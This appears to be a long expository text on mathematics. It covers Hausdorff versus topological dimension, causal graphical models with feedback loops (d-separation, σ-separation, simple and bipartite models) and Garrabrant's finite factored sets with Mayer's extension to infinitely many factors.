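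Hausdorff dimension fails in the opposite direction, since a product's dimension can exceed the sum of its factors' dimensions. Divide the decimal places into blocks that end at places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Let A be the set of numbers in [0, 1] with only zeros in every odd-numbered block, and B the set with only zeros in every even-numbered block. Both sets have Hausdorff dimension 0, because the digits before a long block of zeros determine the number to many more places, so few intervals are needed to cover the set for how short they are. Every number in [0, 1] is the sum of a number in A and a number in B, so addition maps the product of A and B onto [0, 1], which has dimension 1. Addition increases distances by at most a factor of √2, so it can't raise Hausdorff dimension, and the product must have dimension at least 1.

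| | Topological (separable metric spaces) | Hausdorff (sets in Euclidean space) | Box-counting (bounded sets in Euclidean space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-dimensional cube | n | n | n |
| Cantor set | 0 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rationals in [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same for homeomorphic sets | yes | no | no |
| Rule for countable unions | if the parts are closed | yes | no |
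| Product compared with the sum | never more | never less | equal, if both limits exist |

Menger hoped that a few such properties would determine topological dimension. His 1929 axioms require that the empty set, a point and n-dimensional Euclidean space have dimensions −1, 0 and n, that homeomorphic spaces have equal dimensions, and that a subset never has a higher dimension than the whole. They also require that the rule for countable unions of closed sets holds and that every space fits inside a compact one of the same dimension. Menger proved that only the usual dimension satisfies these axioms for subsets of the plane. When the axioms are applied to subsets of all Euclidean spaces, some cohomological dimensions also satisfy them.

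The axioms don't even require dimensions to be whole numbers. Tsuda and Hata (1993), in *Fractional Topological Dimension Function*, constructed a function that satisfies all of them on the finite-dimensional, locally compact, separable metric spaces and takes every non-negative real value. Other sets of axioms do single out covering dimension, such as the one Togo Nishiura gave in 1966 for separable metric spaces. Engelking is unimpressed by the lists proposed so far, because they include conditions that are artificial or too close to the definition. Nishiura's list, for example, includes the inequality for boundaries used to define the small inductive dimension.

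### Szpilrajn's theorem

In 1937 Edward Szpilrajn, later known as Edward Marczewski, showed that the topological dimension of a separable metric space X is the smallest Hausdorff dimension among all metric spaces homeomorphic to X. For the Cantor set, this minimum is 0. As the fraction r shrinks, the Hausdorff dimension log 2/log(1/r) approaches 0, and the sets for different values of r are all homeomorphic.

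Half of the theorem is that topological dimension never exceeds Hausdorff dimension, and its proof uses the small inductive definition. Suppose X has (n+1)-dimensional Hausdorff measure zero. Then we can cover X with small sets, of diameter d, for which the sum of d^(n+1) is tiny. Each covering set meets only those spheres around a given point of X whose radii lie in an interval of length d. If we add up d^n over the sets that meet a given sphere, and then integrate over all radii, each set contributes at most d^n × d = d^(n+1), so the integral is tiny too. Taking better and better covers shows that almost every sphere has n-dimensional measure zero.

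We can repeat the argument inside such a sphere, with n in place of n + 1. After enough steps we reach 0-dimensional measure, which counts points, so a set of measure zero is empty and has dimension −1. Working back up, almost every sphere has topological dimension at most n − 1. Since these spheres contain the boundaries of arbitrarily small balls, X has dimension at most n. Any space whose Hausdorff dimension is less than n + 1 satisfies the initial assumption, so its topological dimension is at most n.

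The other half requires constructing a metric that brings the Hausdorff dimension down to the topological one. Prosser (1970), in *Note on metric dimension*, states a close analogue for compact spaces. Some metric that gives the same topology makes the topological dimension equal to what is essentially the box-counting dimension, which measures how fast the number of sets needed to cover the space grows as the sets shrink.

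Topological and Hausdorff dimension count as rivals under the definition in the first section, since they agree on cubes and disagree on the Cantor set. But Szpilrajn's theorem suggests that they serve different purposes. Hausdorff dimension depends on a space's metric, and topological dimension is the lowest Hausdorff dimension the space can have under any metric that preserves its topology. Testing whether two spaces are homeomorphic requires a number that doesn't depend on the metric. Hausdorff dimension is more useful for comparing how rough two coastlines are, because every unbroken coastline has topological dimension 1. Benoit Mandelbrot used both dimensions when he defined a fractal as a set whose Hausdorff dimension exceeds its topological dimension.

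The small inductive and covering dimensions were closer rivals. Neither depends on the metric and both were meant for the same theorems, so mathematicians had to choose between them once they gave different values for Roy's space. Hausdorff and box-counting dimension also overlap in purpose. For proofs, the rule for countable unions is a strong reason to prefer Hausdorff dimension. But a data set has finitely many points, so its Hausdorff dimension is always 0, and people who estimate a fractal dimension from data often count boxes over a range of sizes instead.

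## Causal models with feedback loops

The basic theory of causal graphs assumes that the arrows never form a loop, but many systems contain feedback. For example, the price of a product affects how much of it people buy, and how much they buy affects the price. This process has no loop when a model follows it through time, because today's price affects tomorrow's purchases. A loop appears when the model leaves time out and describes only the equilibrium the process reaches. Several extensions of the theory cover such models, but they differ on which variables are independent and even on what an intervention is.

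### d-separation

For graphs without loops, we can read conditional independences off the drawing with a rule called *d-separation*. In the greenhouse from the first section, knowing whether there is frost *blocks* the only path between the two thermometers, so their readings are independent given that knowledge. Knowing the middle variable of a chain also blocks the path. If frost causes a low reading and a low reading sets off an alarm, the alarm is independent of frost given the reading.

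The opposite happens when two arrows meet head to head. Suppose that an alarm rings if there is frost, which has probability 0.2, or if its wiring is faulty, which independently has probability 0.1. Frost and the fault are connected only through the alarm, which is a *collider* on the path between them. When the alarm rings, the probability of frost rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If we then find that the wiring is faulty, the probability of frost falls back to 0.2. So frost and the fault are independent, but become dependent once we know that the alarm rang. Hearing that the alarm woke a neighbour would also make them dependent, because it is evidence about the alarm.

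To find out whether X and Y are independent given a set C of other variables, we check every path between them, whichever way its arrows point. C blocks a path in either of two cases:

- C contains a variable on the path that isn't a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and C contains neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects.

X and Y are d-separated given C if C blocks every path between them. The rule is *sound*, because d-separated variables are conditionally independent in every loop-free model with this graph and independent noise. It is also *complete*, because if some path remains open, at least one such model makes X and Y dependent given C. Christopher Meek showed that for discrete models and for linear models with normal noise, the parameter values that produce independences beyond those implied by d-separation form a null set. Conditional orthogonality,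 the central relation of finite factored sets, has a similar soundness and completeness theorem.

### No solution, or too many

Without loops, the equations of a structural causal model always have exactly one solution for given noise. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of equations to show that this need not be true with loops. The equations X = Y and Y = X hold whenever X and Y are equal, so they don't determine a probability distribution. The equations X = Y + 1 and Y = X have no solution.

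Many loops are harmless. If X = aY + E and Y = bX + F, where E and F are independent noise, the equations have exactly one solution unless ab = 1. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that setting X from outside removes the first equation, so a unit increase in X raises Y by b, just as it would without feedback. If a = b = ½ and the noises have equal variance, Y is on average 0.8 higher when we observe X one unit higher, but raising X by one unit raises Y by only 0.5.

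Requiring the model as a whole to have one solution doesn't guarantee that it will have one after an intervention. The equations X = Y + Z, Y = X and Z = 1 − X have only the solution X = Y = 1, Z = 0. But setting Z to 1 leaves X = Y + 1 and Y = X, which have no solution, and setting Z to 0 leaves X = Y and Y = X, which have infinitely many.

### Where d-separation fails

Even if there is a unique solution, d-separation can give wrong answers. The standard counterexample goes back to work by Peter Spirtes in the 1990s. It has four variables and four independent noise terms, each with a standard normal distribution:

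X₁ = E₁

X₂ = E₂

X₃ = X₁X₄ + E₃

X₄ = X₂X₃ + E₄

There are two paths between X₁ and X₂. Conditioning on X₃ blocks X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, because X₃ is not a collider on that path. Conditioning on X₄ blocks X₁ → X₃ ← X₄ ← X₂ for the same reason. By d-separation, X₁ and X₂ should therefore be independent given X₃ and X₄.

To see that they aren't, we can solve the two equations in the loop:

X₃ = (X₁E₄ + E₃)/(1 − X₁X₂)

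X₄ = (X₂E₃ + E₄)/(1 − X₁X₂)

Each pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance by X₁X₂. If this product is close to 1, even small noise makes X₃ and X₄ very large, so moderate values of X₃ and X₄ are evidence that the product isn't close to 1. This is evidence about X₁ and X₂ jointly, and it appears in the joint density of the four variables as a factor |1 − x₁x₂|, which isn't a product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. For example, when X₃ and X₄ are both 0, X₂ has its usual normal distribution if X₁ is 0. If X₁ is 1 instead, the normal density of X₂ is multiplied by |1 − x₂| and rescaled, so values near 1 become very unlikely.

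In a linear model, fixed coefficients a and b replace X₁ and X₂ inside the loop, so the extra factor is the constant |1 − ab|, which creates no dependence. Discrete variables have no such factor. If the equations always have exactly one solution, the probability of a combination of values is the probability that the noise makes every equation true, which is a product with one term per equation.

Judea Pearl and Rina Dechter published a theorem in 1996 that d-separation holds for discrete models with loops, but Radford Neal found a counterexample in 2000. The proof was repaired by adding a hypothesis, as with Cauchy's theorem on series. The added hypothesis is that, for every variable, the equations for it and all its direct and indirect causes together have exactly one solution. For linear models, it is enough that the whole system has one solution, that noise enters every equation and that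 the noise has a density.

### σ-separation

In *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017), Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij gave a rule, *σ-separation*, that also works for nonlinear continuous models. Two variables are in the same *component* if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or indirectly. Under σ-separation, a known variable that isn't a collider blocks a path only if it has an arrow along that path to a variable in another component. Colliders are treated as in d-separation.

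In the counterexample, X₃ and X₄ form one component. On the first path, the arrow out of X₃ leads to X₄, so knowing X₃ no longer blocks the path. X₄ is a collider on this path, and knowing it keeps the path open. So X₁ and X₂ aren't σ-separated, and the rule no longer gives the false prediction. It can still give useful ones, because if X₄ had a further effect X₅ outside the loop, knowing X₄ would block every path from X₁ to X₅.

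The new rule works because we can replace each loop with its solution, as in the formulas for X₃ and X₄ above. The resulting model has the same probability distribution but no loop. In its graph, X₁ and X₂ each have arrows to both X₃ and X₄, which also share noise. Applying d-separation to the new graph amounts to applying σ-separation to the old one. This holds whenever the equations of each component have exactly one solution for any values of the variables outside it.

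On a graph without loops, every component is a single variable, so the two rules agree. With loops, every independence that follows from σ-separation also follows from d-separation, but the converse can fail. In the linear version of the counterexample, X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃ and X₄, which follows from d-separation but not from σ-separation. People who know their model is linear therefore have good reason to keep using d-separation.

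It is less clear whether σ-separation is complete. The supplement to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* described formulating and proving a completeness result as an open problem. But in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) say that Forré and Mooij proved completeness for one class of models.

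Ferradini and colleagues propose a third rule, p-separation, which is sound and complete for models whose variables take finitely many values. It agrees with d-separation on graphs without loops and covers every model except those with no solution. If a model has several solutions, they must first choose a probability distribution, using a method inspired by quantum teleportation. They cut the loop at one arrow, feed in a uniformly random guess for the missing value, and keep only the runs in which the guess matches the value that comes back. For X = Y and Y = X with possible values 0 and 1, the guess always matches, so each value gets probability ½.

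This method can change the distribution of the noise. Suppose X always copies Y, and a fair coin decides whether Y copies X (heads) or is 0 (tails). After heads every guess matches, but after tails only half of them do, so heads has probability ⅔ among the runs we keep. Anyone who thinks of noise as an outside influence with a fixed distribution will find this hard to accept.

### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues instead looked for a class of models with loops that keeps the convenient properties of models without them. They call a structural causal model *simple* if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution, whatever the values of the other variables. (Noise values with total probability zero don't count.) Every model without loops is simple. The linear loop between X and Y is simple unless ab = 1. The system with X = Y + Z, Y = X and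 Z = 1 − X isn't simple, because no value of Z gives the equations for X and Y exactly one solution.

The main properties follow quickly from the definition. After an intervention, the remaining equations still have exactly one solution. *Marginalization* hides a set of variables by solving their equations in terms of the other variables and substituting the results. Both operations produce another simple model, so σ-separation still holds afterwards.

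The definition also rules out models whose graphs misrepresent causes. In one of Bongers and colleagues' examples, X₁ is noise, X₃ = X₃ and X₄ = X₃. The equation for X₂ is X₂ = 1 if X₁ and X₃ are equal, and X₂ = X₂ + 1 otherwise. Since X₂ = X₂ + 1 is impossible, X₃ equals X₁ in every solution. Changing X₁ therefore changes X₄, although no chain of arrows leads from X₁ to X₄. The model isn't simple, because X₃ = X₃ doesn't determine X₃.

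Bongers and colleagues say that the product counterexample is simple, but its loop has no solution if we fix X₁ = 2 and X₂ = ½. Restricting X₁ and X₂ to values strictly between −1 and 1 makes the model simple and keeps the dependence, so simple models do still need σ-separation.

One reason to choose this class is that, apart from a technicality about null sets, the simple models are the ones that have exactly one solution after every possible intervention. This is because intervening on all variables outside a subset leaves exactly the equations for that subset. Extending the class requires either accepting interventions without a definite result or choosing among several solutions. The larger class of *modular* models does the latter by specifying a compatible solution for every loop in advance.

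*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025), a set of lecture notes, extends much of the standard theory to simple models "with relatively little extra work". This includes the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions from other probabilities, and the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which infers features of a causal graph from data. More recent work builds on the same definitions. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses only simple models to ensure that the distributions it needs exist, and *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) uses σ-separation to look for good predictors. What such methods can learn is limited, because different feedback structures can imply the same conditional independences.

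### Systems at equilibrium

Feedback at equilibrium was a main reason for allowing loops, but simple models can't describe all of it. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) argue in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* that even structural causal models in general are too inflexible, and illustrate this with a biochemical reaction.

A simpler reaction shows the problem. Suppose substances A and B turn into each other at equal rates in a closed vessel, and their total amount is 10. At equilibrium there are 5 units of each. If someone holds A at 3 by adding or removing some of it, B also settles at 3, and the total is 6 instead of 10. Holding B at 3 has the same effect on A.

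No structural causal model with only these two variables describes all of this correctly. B must equal whatever value we hold A at, so the equation for B must be true exactly when B = A. Likewise, the equation for A must be true exactly when A = B. This is the earlier system X = Y, Y = X, now describing ordinary chemistry, and without an intervention its solutions are all pairs of equal amounts, instead of only 5 and 5.

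Blom and colleagues' *causal constraints models* solve the problem by specifying, for each equation, the interventions under which it still holds. For the reaction, we add the equation A + B = 10, which holds only while nobody fixes A or B. Such models can be built from differential equations and initial conditions, and can include laws like the ideal gas law. But Bongers and colleagues point out that these models lack a single graph from which one can read both independences and causal effects.

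Another difficulty is that setting a variable to a value may not be a well-defined intervention. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, studies a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Three equations hold at equilibrium:

- Outflow through the drain equals inflow.
- Outflow equals the drain's area times the square root of the pressure.
- Pressure equals gravity times depth.

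If the inflow is 2 and the drain area and gravity are both 1 in suitable units, the outflow is 2 and the pressure and depth are both 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1, each replacing a different equation.

| Procedure | Equation replaced | Outflow through drain | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut the tub down to height 1 and let it overflow | outflow = inflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
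| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | outflow from pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at height 1, completely full | pressure from depth | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A structural causal model gives each variable its own equation, so it has only one way to set the depth. If we solve the bathtub's equations in order, inflow determines outflow, outflow determines pressure, and pressure determines depth. Setting the depth then corresponds to sealing the tub. But the other two procedures also change exactly one physical mechanism, and cutting down the tub is not unusual, which counts against treating sealing as the only true intervention on depth.

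Mooij's solution is to draw a graph with one kind of node for variables and another for equations, and to name the replaced equation in every intervention. Tineke Blom, Mirthe van Diepen and Mooij had already proposed this notation in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020). In the bathtub example, any of the three equations can be replaced with a fixed value for outflow, pressure or depth. Six of these nine interventions leave a system with a unique solution, and the other three generally leave one with no solution. For instance, outflow can't equal an inflow of 2 and also be set to 1.

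These *bipartite* models include all structural causal models and are a special case of causal constraints models. Unlike causal constraints models, they have a single graph for both causes and independences. Mooij proves that a fourth separation rule, B-separation, is sound for them if each group of equations that must be solved together has a unique solution. By this rule, for example, moving the bathtub to Mars changes the depth but not the joint distribution of pressure and outflow.

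One complication is that an intervention can reverse the causal order. When the tub overflows, depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Methods for learning simple models from data already exist, but Mooij leaves such methods for bipartite models to future work. For now, simple models are better for inferring causes from data, and bipartite or causal constraints models are better for equilibrium systems whose equations are already known. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) notes that Mooij's group has worked on both approaches, as well as on models that explicitly represent changes over time.

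## Finite factored sets and their infinite extensions

Causal models, with or without loops, start from a list of variables that somebody has chosen. According to Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, much of what people infer about causes from data depends on this choice, and it can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. Considering every variable definable on a set of possible worlds would avoid the choice, but many of these variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's graph-based methods for inferring causes from observations handle such variables badly. Garrabrant's theory avoids this problem by not using a graph.

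In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant traced the theory to a puzzle about agents. An agent's prediction of the future influences its choice, which in turn influences the future. This looks like a loop if we treat the prediction and the future as the same variable. Garrabrant hoped to remove the loop by treating the prediction as a coarser version of the future, which can come earlier than the future does. This requires a theory of time in which one variable can be a function of another.

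### Factors, history and time

We can write a night in the greenhouse from the first section as a string of three bits. The first bit is 1 if there is frost, the second if the left thermometer errs, and the third if the right thermometer errs. A variable is any way of dividing the eight strings into groups, with one group for each value. The left reading, for example, is "low" on 100, 101, 010 and 011, and not low on the other four.

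A *factorization* is a set of variables, called factors, each with at least two values, such that each combination of their values picks out exactly one string. The three bits form a factorization, and so do frost and the two readings. A set of eight elements has 1,681 factorizations. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. Garrabrant suggests thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness from which everything else follows.

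The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the variable's value. With the three bits as factors, the history of the left reading consists of frost and the left error. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor. One variable is *before* another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before if it is a proper subset. So frost and the left error are orthogonal, and both are strictly before the left reading. The two readings aren't orthogonal, because both histories contain frost. A variable is never later than a finer one from which we can compute it, as the puzzle about predictions required.

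The order depends on the factorization. If we take frost and the two readings as factors, the history of the left error consists of frost and the left reading, so the error comes after the reading.

A smallest set exists because if two sets of factors, C and D, each fix a variable, then so does their overlap. If two strings agree on the overlap, we can build a third that copies the first on C and the second everywhere else. The third also agrees with the second on all of D, so the variable has the same value on all three. With finitely many factors, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach the smallest set.

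The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set C of factors that meets two conditions. The first is that the factors in C determine the variable within the event. Conditioning adds the second, which is that the values the event allows for C don't depend on the values of the other factors. If we take two strings from the event and combine the C-values of one with the remaining values of the other, the result must also belong to the event. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if their histories are disjoint given each value of the third.

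Suppose the left reading is low. The frost bit fixes whether there is frost, but combining the frost bit of 100 with the other bits of 010 gives 110, where the reading isn't low. The history of frost therefore grows to include the left error, and the left error has the same history. So frost and the left error stop being orthogonal given the reading, like the two causes of an alarm in the previous section. The two readings aren't orthogonal at first, but they become orthogonal given frost, because one then depends only on the left error and the other only on the right error.

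Garrabrant also uses conditional orthogonality to define what it means for an agent to observe an event. Suppose a fourth bit is the greenhouse owner's choice of whether to heat if the left reading is low, and the heater stays off otherwise. The owner observes the low reading in this sense because the choice is orthogonal to whether the reading is low and, when it isn't low, to everything the owner cares about. The owner can therefore safely choose as if the reading were low.

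### The fundamental theorem

A *product distribution* is one that makes the factors independent. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given it in every product distribution. This is the counterpart of the soundness and completeness of d-separation. Independence in a single product distribution is not enough for orthogonality. If the left thermometer errs with probability ½, its reading is independent of frost, although the two are not orthogonal because both histories contain frost. Any other error probability makes them dependent, unless frost has probability 0 or 1.

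Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. Write f₀ and f₁ for the probabilities that the frost bit is 0 or 1, and similarly l₀, l₁, r₀ and r₁ for the two errors. The polynomial for a low left reading is

(f₁l₀ + f₀l₁)(r₀ + r₁)

The first bracket can't be factored further because the event ties frost to the left error. The second is separate because the event doesn't constrain the right error.

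X and Y are independent given an event z if P(z)P(x and y and z) = P(x and z)P(y and z) for all their values x and y. If this holds in every product distribution, it is an identity between polynomials. Irreducible polynomials behave like prime numbers, in the second sense from the first section, so each irreducible piece of P(z) must divide P(x and z) or P(y and z). Garrabrant shows that each piece divides P(x and z) for every x, or P(y and z) for every y. In the first case X doesn't depend on the factors in that piece, and in the second Y doesn't, so no factor can be in both histories.

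The theorem makes it possible to infer time from data. Suppose two-bit strings occur with these frequencies: 0.63 for 00, 0.07 for 01, 0.03 for 10 and 0.27 for 11. The two bits are dependent. If they were the only variables, Pearl's method couldn't determine which comes first, because an arrow in either direction fits the data. But the bits are equal with probability 0.9 whatever the first bit is, so the first bit is independent of whether they are equal. If this independence isn't a coincidence, the first bit is orthogonal to the variable that records whether the bits are equal.

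We can compute the first bit from the second bit and whether the two are equal, so every factor in the first bit's history must belong to the history of the second bit or of equality. None can belong to the history of equality, so they all belong to the second bit's history. By the same argument, the second bit's history also contains the history of equality. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second in every factored set that could have produced the data, including those with hidden factors.

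Garrabrant also uses such results to test which concepts are primitive, with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It can also be described by its number and whether it is "grue" (green and 0, or blue and 1), but in this analysis number and color are primitive and grueness is derived.

### Five laws of irrelevance

Garrabrant's choice between infinite extensions depends on the *compositional semigraphoid axioms*. These are easiest to follow if we read "X and Y are orthogonal given Z" as "once we know Z, Y is irrelevant to X". Everything below is conditional on Z.

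- *Symmetry*: if Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
- *Decomposition*: if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then each of them is.
- *Weak union*: if Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then Y is still irrelevant after we learn W.
- *Contraction*: if Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X after we learn Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.
- *Composition*: if Y and W are each irrelevant to X, then so are the two together.

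Independence obeys the first four laws in any probability distribution, but it can violate the fifth, composition. For example, if two bits are independent fair coin flips, the first bit is independent of the second and also of whether the two are equal, but the second bit and whether the two are equal together determine the first. Orthogonality obeys all five laws on finite sets. Composition holds because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories.

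Fair coins are awkward for the theory because their independences don't match those of any factored set. In the interview, Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as the freedom to swap two bits, but he had not worked out the idea.

### What breaks with infinitely many bits

An infinite example is the set of all infinite strings of bits, with one factor for each bit. One variable on this set is the answer to "are there finitely many ones?". The bits from the tenth onwards fix the answer, as do the bits from the thousandth onwards or from any other point. No bit belongs to all of these sets, so their overlap is empty, and the empty set doesn't fix the answer. The variable therefore has no smallest sufficient set, and so no history. The overlap argument above works for any finite number of sets, but not for infinitely many.

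The second test example has two variables, "is every bit 0?" and "is every bit 1?". Each variable's history contains every bit, since a "yes" is never certain while one bit is unknown. So it seems they shouldn't be orthogonal, but they are independent in every product distribution. If bit n is 1 with probability p_n, the probability of all ones times the probability of all zeros is the product of p_n(1 − p_n) over all n. Each term is at most ¼, so the product is 0. At least one of the two events must therefore have probability 0, and such an event is independent of everything.

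The verdict and the fundamental theorem can't both be kept, and Garrabrant kept the verdict. In the interview, Garrabrant considered the objection that someone checking for all zeros could stop at the first 1, and replied that this framework requires specifying in advance which bits will be used. Garrabrant also thought that restricting the variables might save the theorem, but that the usual restriction, to measurable variables, wouldn't be enough; both test examples are measurable.

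### Three candidates

Garrabrant's three rival definitions of orthogonality for infinite factored sets are these:

1. X and Y are orthogonal if there are two disjoint sets of factors, one sufficient for X and one for Y. (When we condition on an event, "sufficient" includes the requirement about combining strings.) X is before Y if everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, which is equivalent to the old definition on finite sets.
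2. The history of a variable is the overlap of all its sufficient sets, whether or not the overlap is itself sufficient. Orthogonality still means disjoint histories.
3. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if we can merge the factors into finitely many groups so that X and Y are orthogonal given Z when each group counts as a single factor.

All three definitions make "all zeros?" and "all ones?" non-orthogonal, so none of them preserves the fundamental theorem. They differ on "finitely many ones?". A set of bits is sufficient for this variable only if it leaves out only finitely many bits. Two such sets always overlap, so by the first definition the variable isn't orthogonal to itself. The third definition gives the same result, because at least one group must contain infinitely many bits, and the variable depends on that group. By the second definition, the variable has an empty history, so it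 is orthogonal to everything, including itself, whereas on finite sets only a constant is orthogonal to itself.

Probability theory supports the second definition. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, if the bits are independent, an event that no finite number of them can influence has probability 0 or 1. The question "Finitely many ones?" therefore has the same answer almost surely, which makes it independent of itself. The paper allows that the odd result may be a feature. In the interview, Garrabrant nevertheless disliked the definition, and he agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that it took some weird steps to reach the right answer.

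Garrabrant prefers the third definition because of a conjecture that it is the only one of the three that can satisfy all five laws. The paper doesn't prove the conjecture, but small examples confirm that the other two definitions can't satisfy all five.

Contraction fails under the first definition if we add one more factor, a whole number N. Whether only finitely many bits are ones is orthogonal to N. Given any value of N, it is also orthogonal to the Nth bit, because the bits after the Nth are enough to determine it. By contraction, it should then be orthogonal to N and the Nth bit together. But a set of factors that determines the Nth bit for every value of N must contain every bit, which leaves no bits to determine whether only finitely many are ones.

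The second definition breaks weak union. Let F be "finitely many ones?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let W be whether F equals the first bit. F has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the first bit and W together. By weak union, it should then be orthogonal to the first bit given W. But when W is "yes", F and the first bit are the same variable, and this event makes the first bit depend on the infinite tail of the string. Every sufficient set must therefore contain the first bit and all but finitely many of the others. These sets have only the first bit in common, so it is in both histories, and F is not orthogonal to the first bit given W. Garrabrant had left open whether the first two definitions might obey the laws for variables with finitely many values. The second does not, because F, W and the first bit each have only two values.

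Neither example counts against the third definition. In the first example, a single grouping has to work for every N, and one of its groups contains infinitely many bits. "Finitely many ones?" depends on that group, and for some N the Nth bit does too, so the two aren't orthogonal given N and contraction doesn't apply. In the second example, F isn't orthogonal to the first bit and W together, so weak union doesn't apply. The positive half of the conjecture is plausible because any two finite groupings have a finite common refinement, where one can try to repeat the finite proofs.

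A major reason for wanting an infinite theory was to model continuous time. In a causal graph, each variable depends on its direct causes, but in continuous time no moment comes directly before another. Factored sets don't need direct causes, since they define "before" only by comparing histories, and there can always be another history between two given ones. Because every partition counts as a variable, one can also describe a stretch of time at any level of detail. Garrabrant hoped this would lead to applications in physics, but expected to leave the infinite case to other people.

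### First attempts

Alexander Appel restricted which partitions count as variables. This made something close to the second definition workable, and Appel proved one direction of the fundamental theorem.

Filan studied countable sets with finitely many factors. Garrabrant had conjectured that the theorem holds for any set with finitely many factors. Histories exist for these sets because finitely many factors have only finitely many subsets. But an event can contain infinitely many elements, so its polynomial can have infinitely many terms, and Garrabrant's proof doesn't apply directly. Neither test example can arise in this setting, since both need infinitely many factors.

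### Mayer's extension

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer 2025, first posted in 2024) extends the fundamental theorem to any number of factors by ignoring null sets. The theory starts from a family of factors and a *reference measure*, a fixed probability distribution under which the factors are independent. "Every product distribution" now means every product distribution with the same null sets as the reference measure. A set of factors fixes a variable if we can compute the variable from those factors except on a null set.

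For conditional histories, Mayer replaces the requirement about combining strings with a requirement that the factors in the set be probabilistically independent of the remaining factors given Z. The set may vary with the value of Z. Checking independence under the reference measure is enough, because it then holds under all the other distributions. The history of X given Z is the smallest set that meets this requirement and, together with Z, determines X.

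This time a smallest set always exists. Every tail of the bits is sufficient for "finitely many ones?", and the intersection of the tails is empty, as before. But the variable is constant except on a null set, so the empty set is sufficient too. Mayer's general proof resembles the usual proof of the zero-one law. If every set in a shrinking sequence determines an event, then the event is independent of itself given the intersection (and Z), so the intersection determines it.

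If the reference measure makes the bits fair and independent, "Finitely many ones?" has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself. "All zeros?" and "all ones?" are both "no" with probability 1, so they also have empty histories and are orthogonal to each other, which is the conclusion Garrabrant rejected.

Another reference measure changes the histories but not these two results. Let bit n be 1 with probability 1/2^(n+1). The probability of all zeros is then ¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × …, or about 0.578, and the history of "all zeros?" contains every bit. The probability of all ones is still 0, so the history of "all ones?" is empty and the two questions are still orthogonal.

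| Definition | "Finitely many ones?" orthogonal to itself | "All zeros?" orthogonal to "all ones?" | Fundamental theorem | Five laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | no | no | fails | contraction fails |
| Second candidate | yes | no | fails | weak union fails |
| Third candidate | no | no | fails | conjectured to hold |
| Mayer's | yes | yes | holds, relative to a reference measure | hold |

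One direction of Mayer's theorem, from disjoint histories to independence, follows quickly from the definition. The other needs a new proof, since polynomials no longer work. Its main step is easiest to see without conditioning. Suppose that P and Q are product distributions that differ only in how one factor is distributed. Their average R is then also a product distribution. If events A and B are independent under P, Q and R, then R(A)R(B) = R(A and B) becomes

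¼(P(A) + Q(A))(P(B) + Q(B)) = ½(P(A)P(B) + Q(A)Q(B))

which rearranges to

(P(A) − Q(A))(P(B) − Q(B)) = 0

So changing the distribution of one factor can't change the probabilities of both A and B. Mayer then shows that if X and Y are independent in every allowed distribution, each factor is irrelevant to X or irrelevant to Y, whatever the change. The history of a variable is exactly the set of factors relevant to it.

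Mayer also proves that independence without orthogonality is exceptional. If two variables aren't orthogonal, any distribution that makes them independent has distributions arbitrarily close to it that make them dependent. This supports inferring orthogonality from observed independence, a step that inferences about time depend on.

The five laws now follow easily. Independence satisfies the first four in each distribution, so by the theorem orthogonality satisfies them too. The fifth, composition, holds because the history of a pair is still the union of the two histories. The earlier counterexample no longer violates weak union. Under the fair reference measure, F is constant except on a null set, so W determines the first bit, and given W both F and the first bit have empty histories.

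Mayer's definition is closest to the second candidate, since the history is again the overlap of all sufficient sets. Garrabrant's candidate failed because that overlap might not be sufficient, but it always is once we ignore null sets.

### Four conditions for a history

Mayer also proves that, among all ways of assigning a set of factors to each X and Z, the history is the unique largest one that meets four conditions, up to null sets.

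1. The history of X given Z depends only on the value of Z.
2. X and Y have disjoint histories given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every allowed distribution.
3. If we can compute X from Y, then the history of X is part of the history of Y.
4. If a factor belongs to the history of all the factors together, then it also belongs to the history of any group of factors that contains it.

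The fourth condition ties each label to its own factor. Without it, one could shuffle the labels and still meet the other three conditions. Mayer prefers the largest assignment because larger histories make it harder for two variables to count as orthogonal. But the second condition already determines which pairs are orthogonal, so choosing the largest assignment affects only the histories and the order in time.

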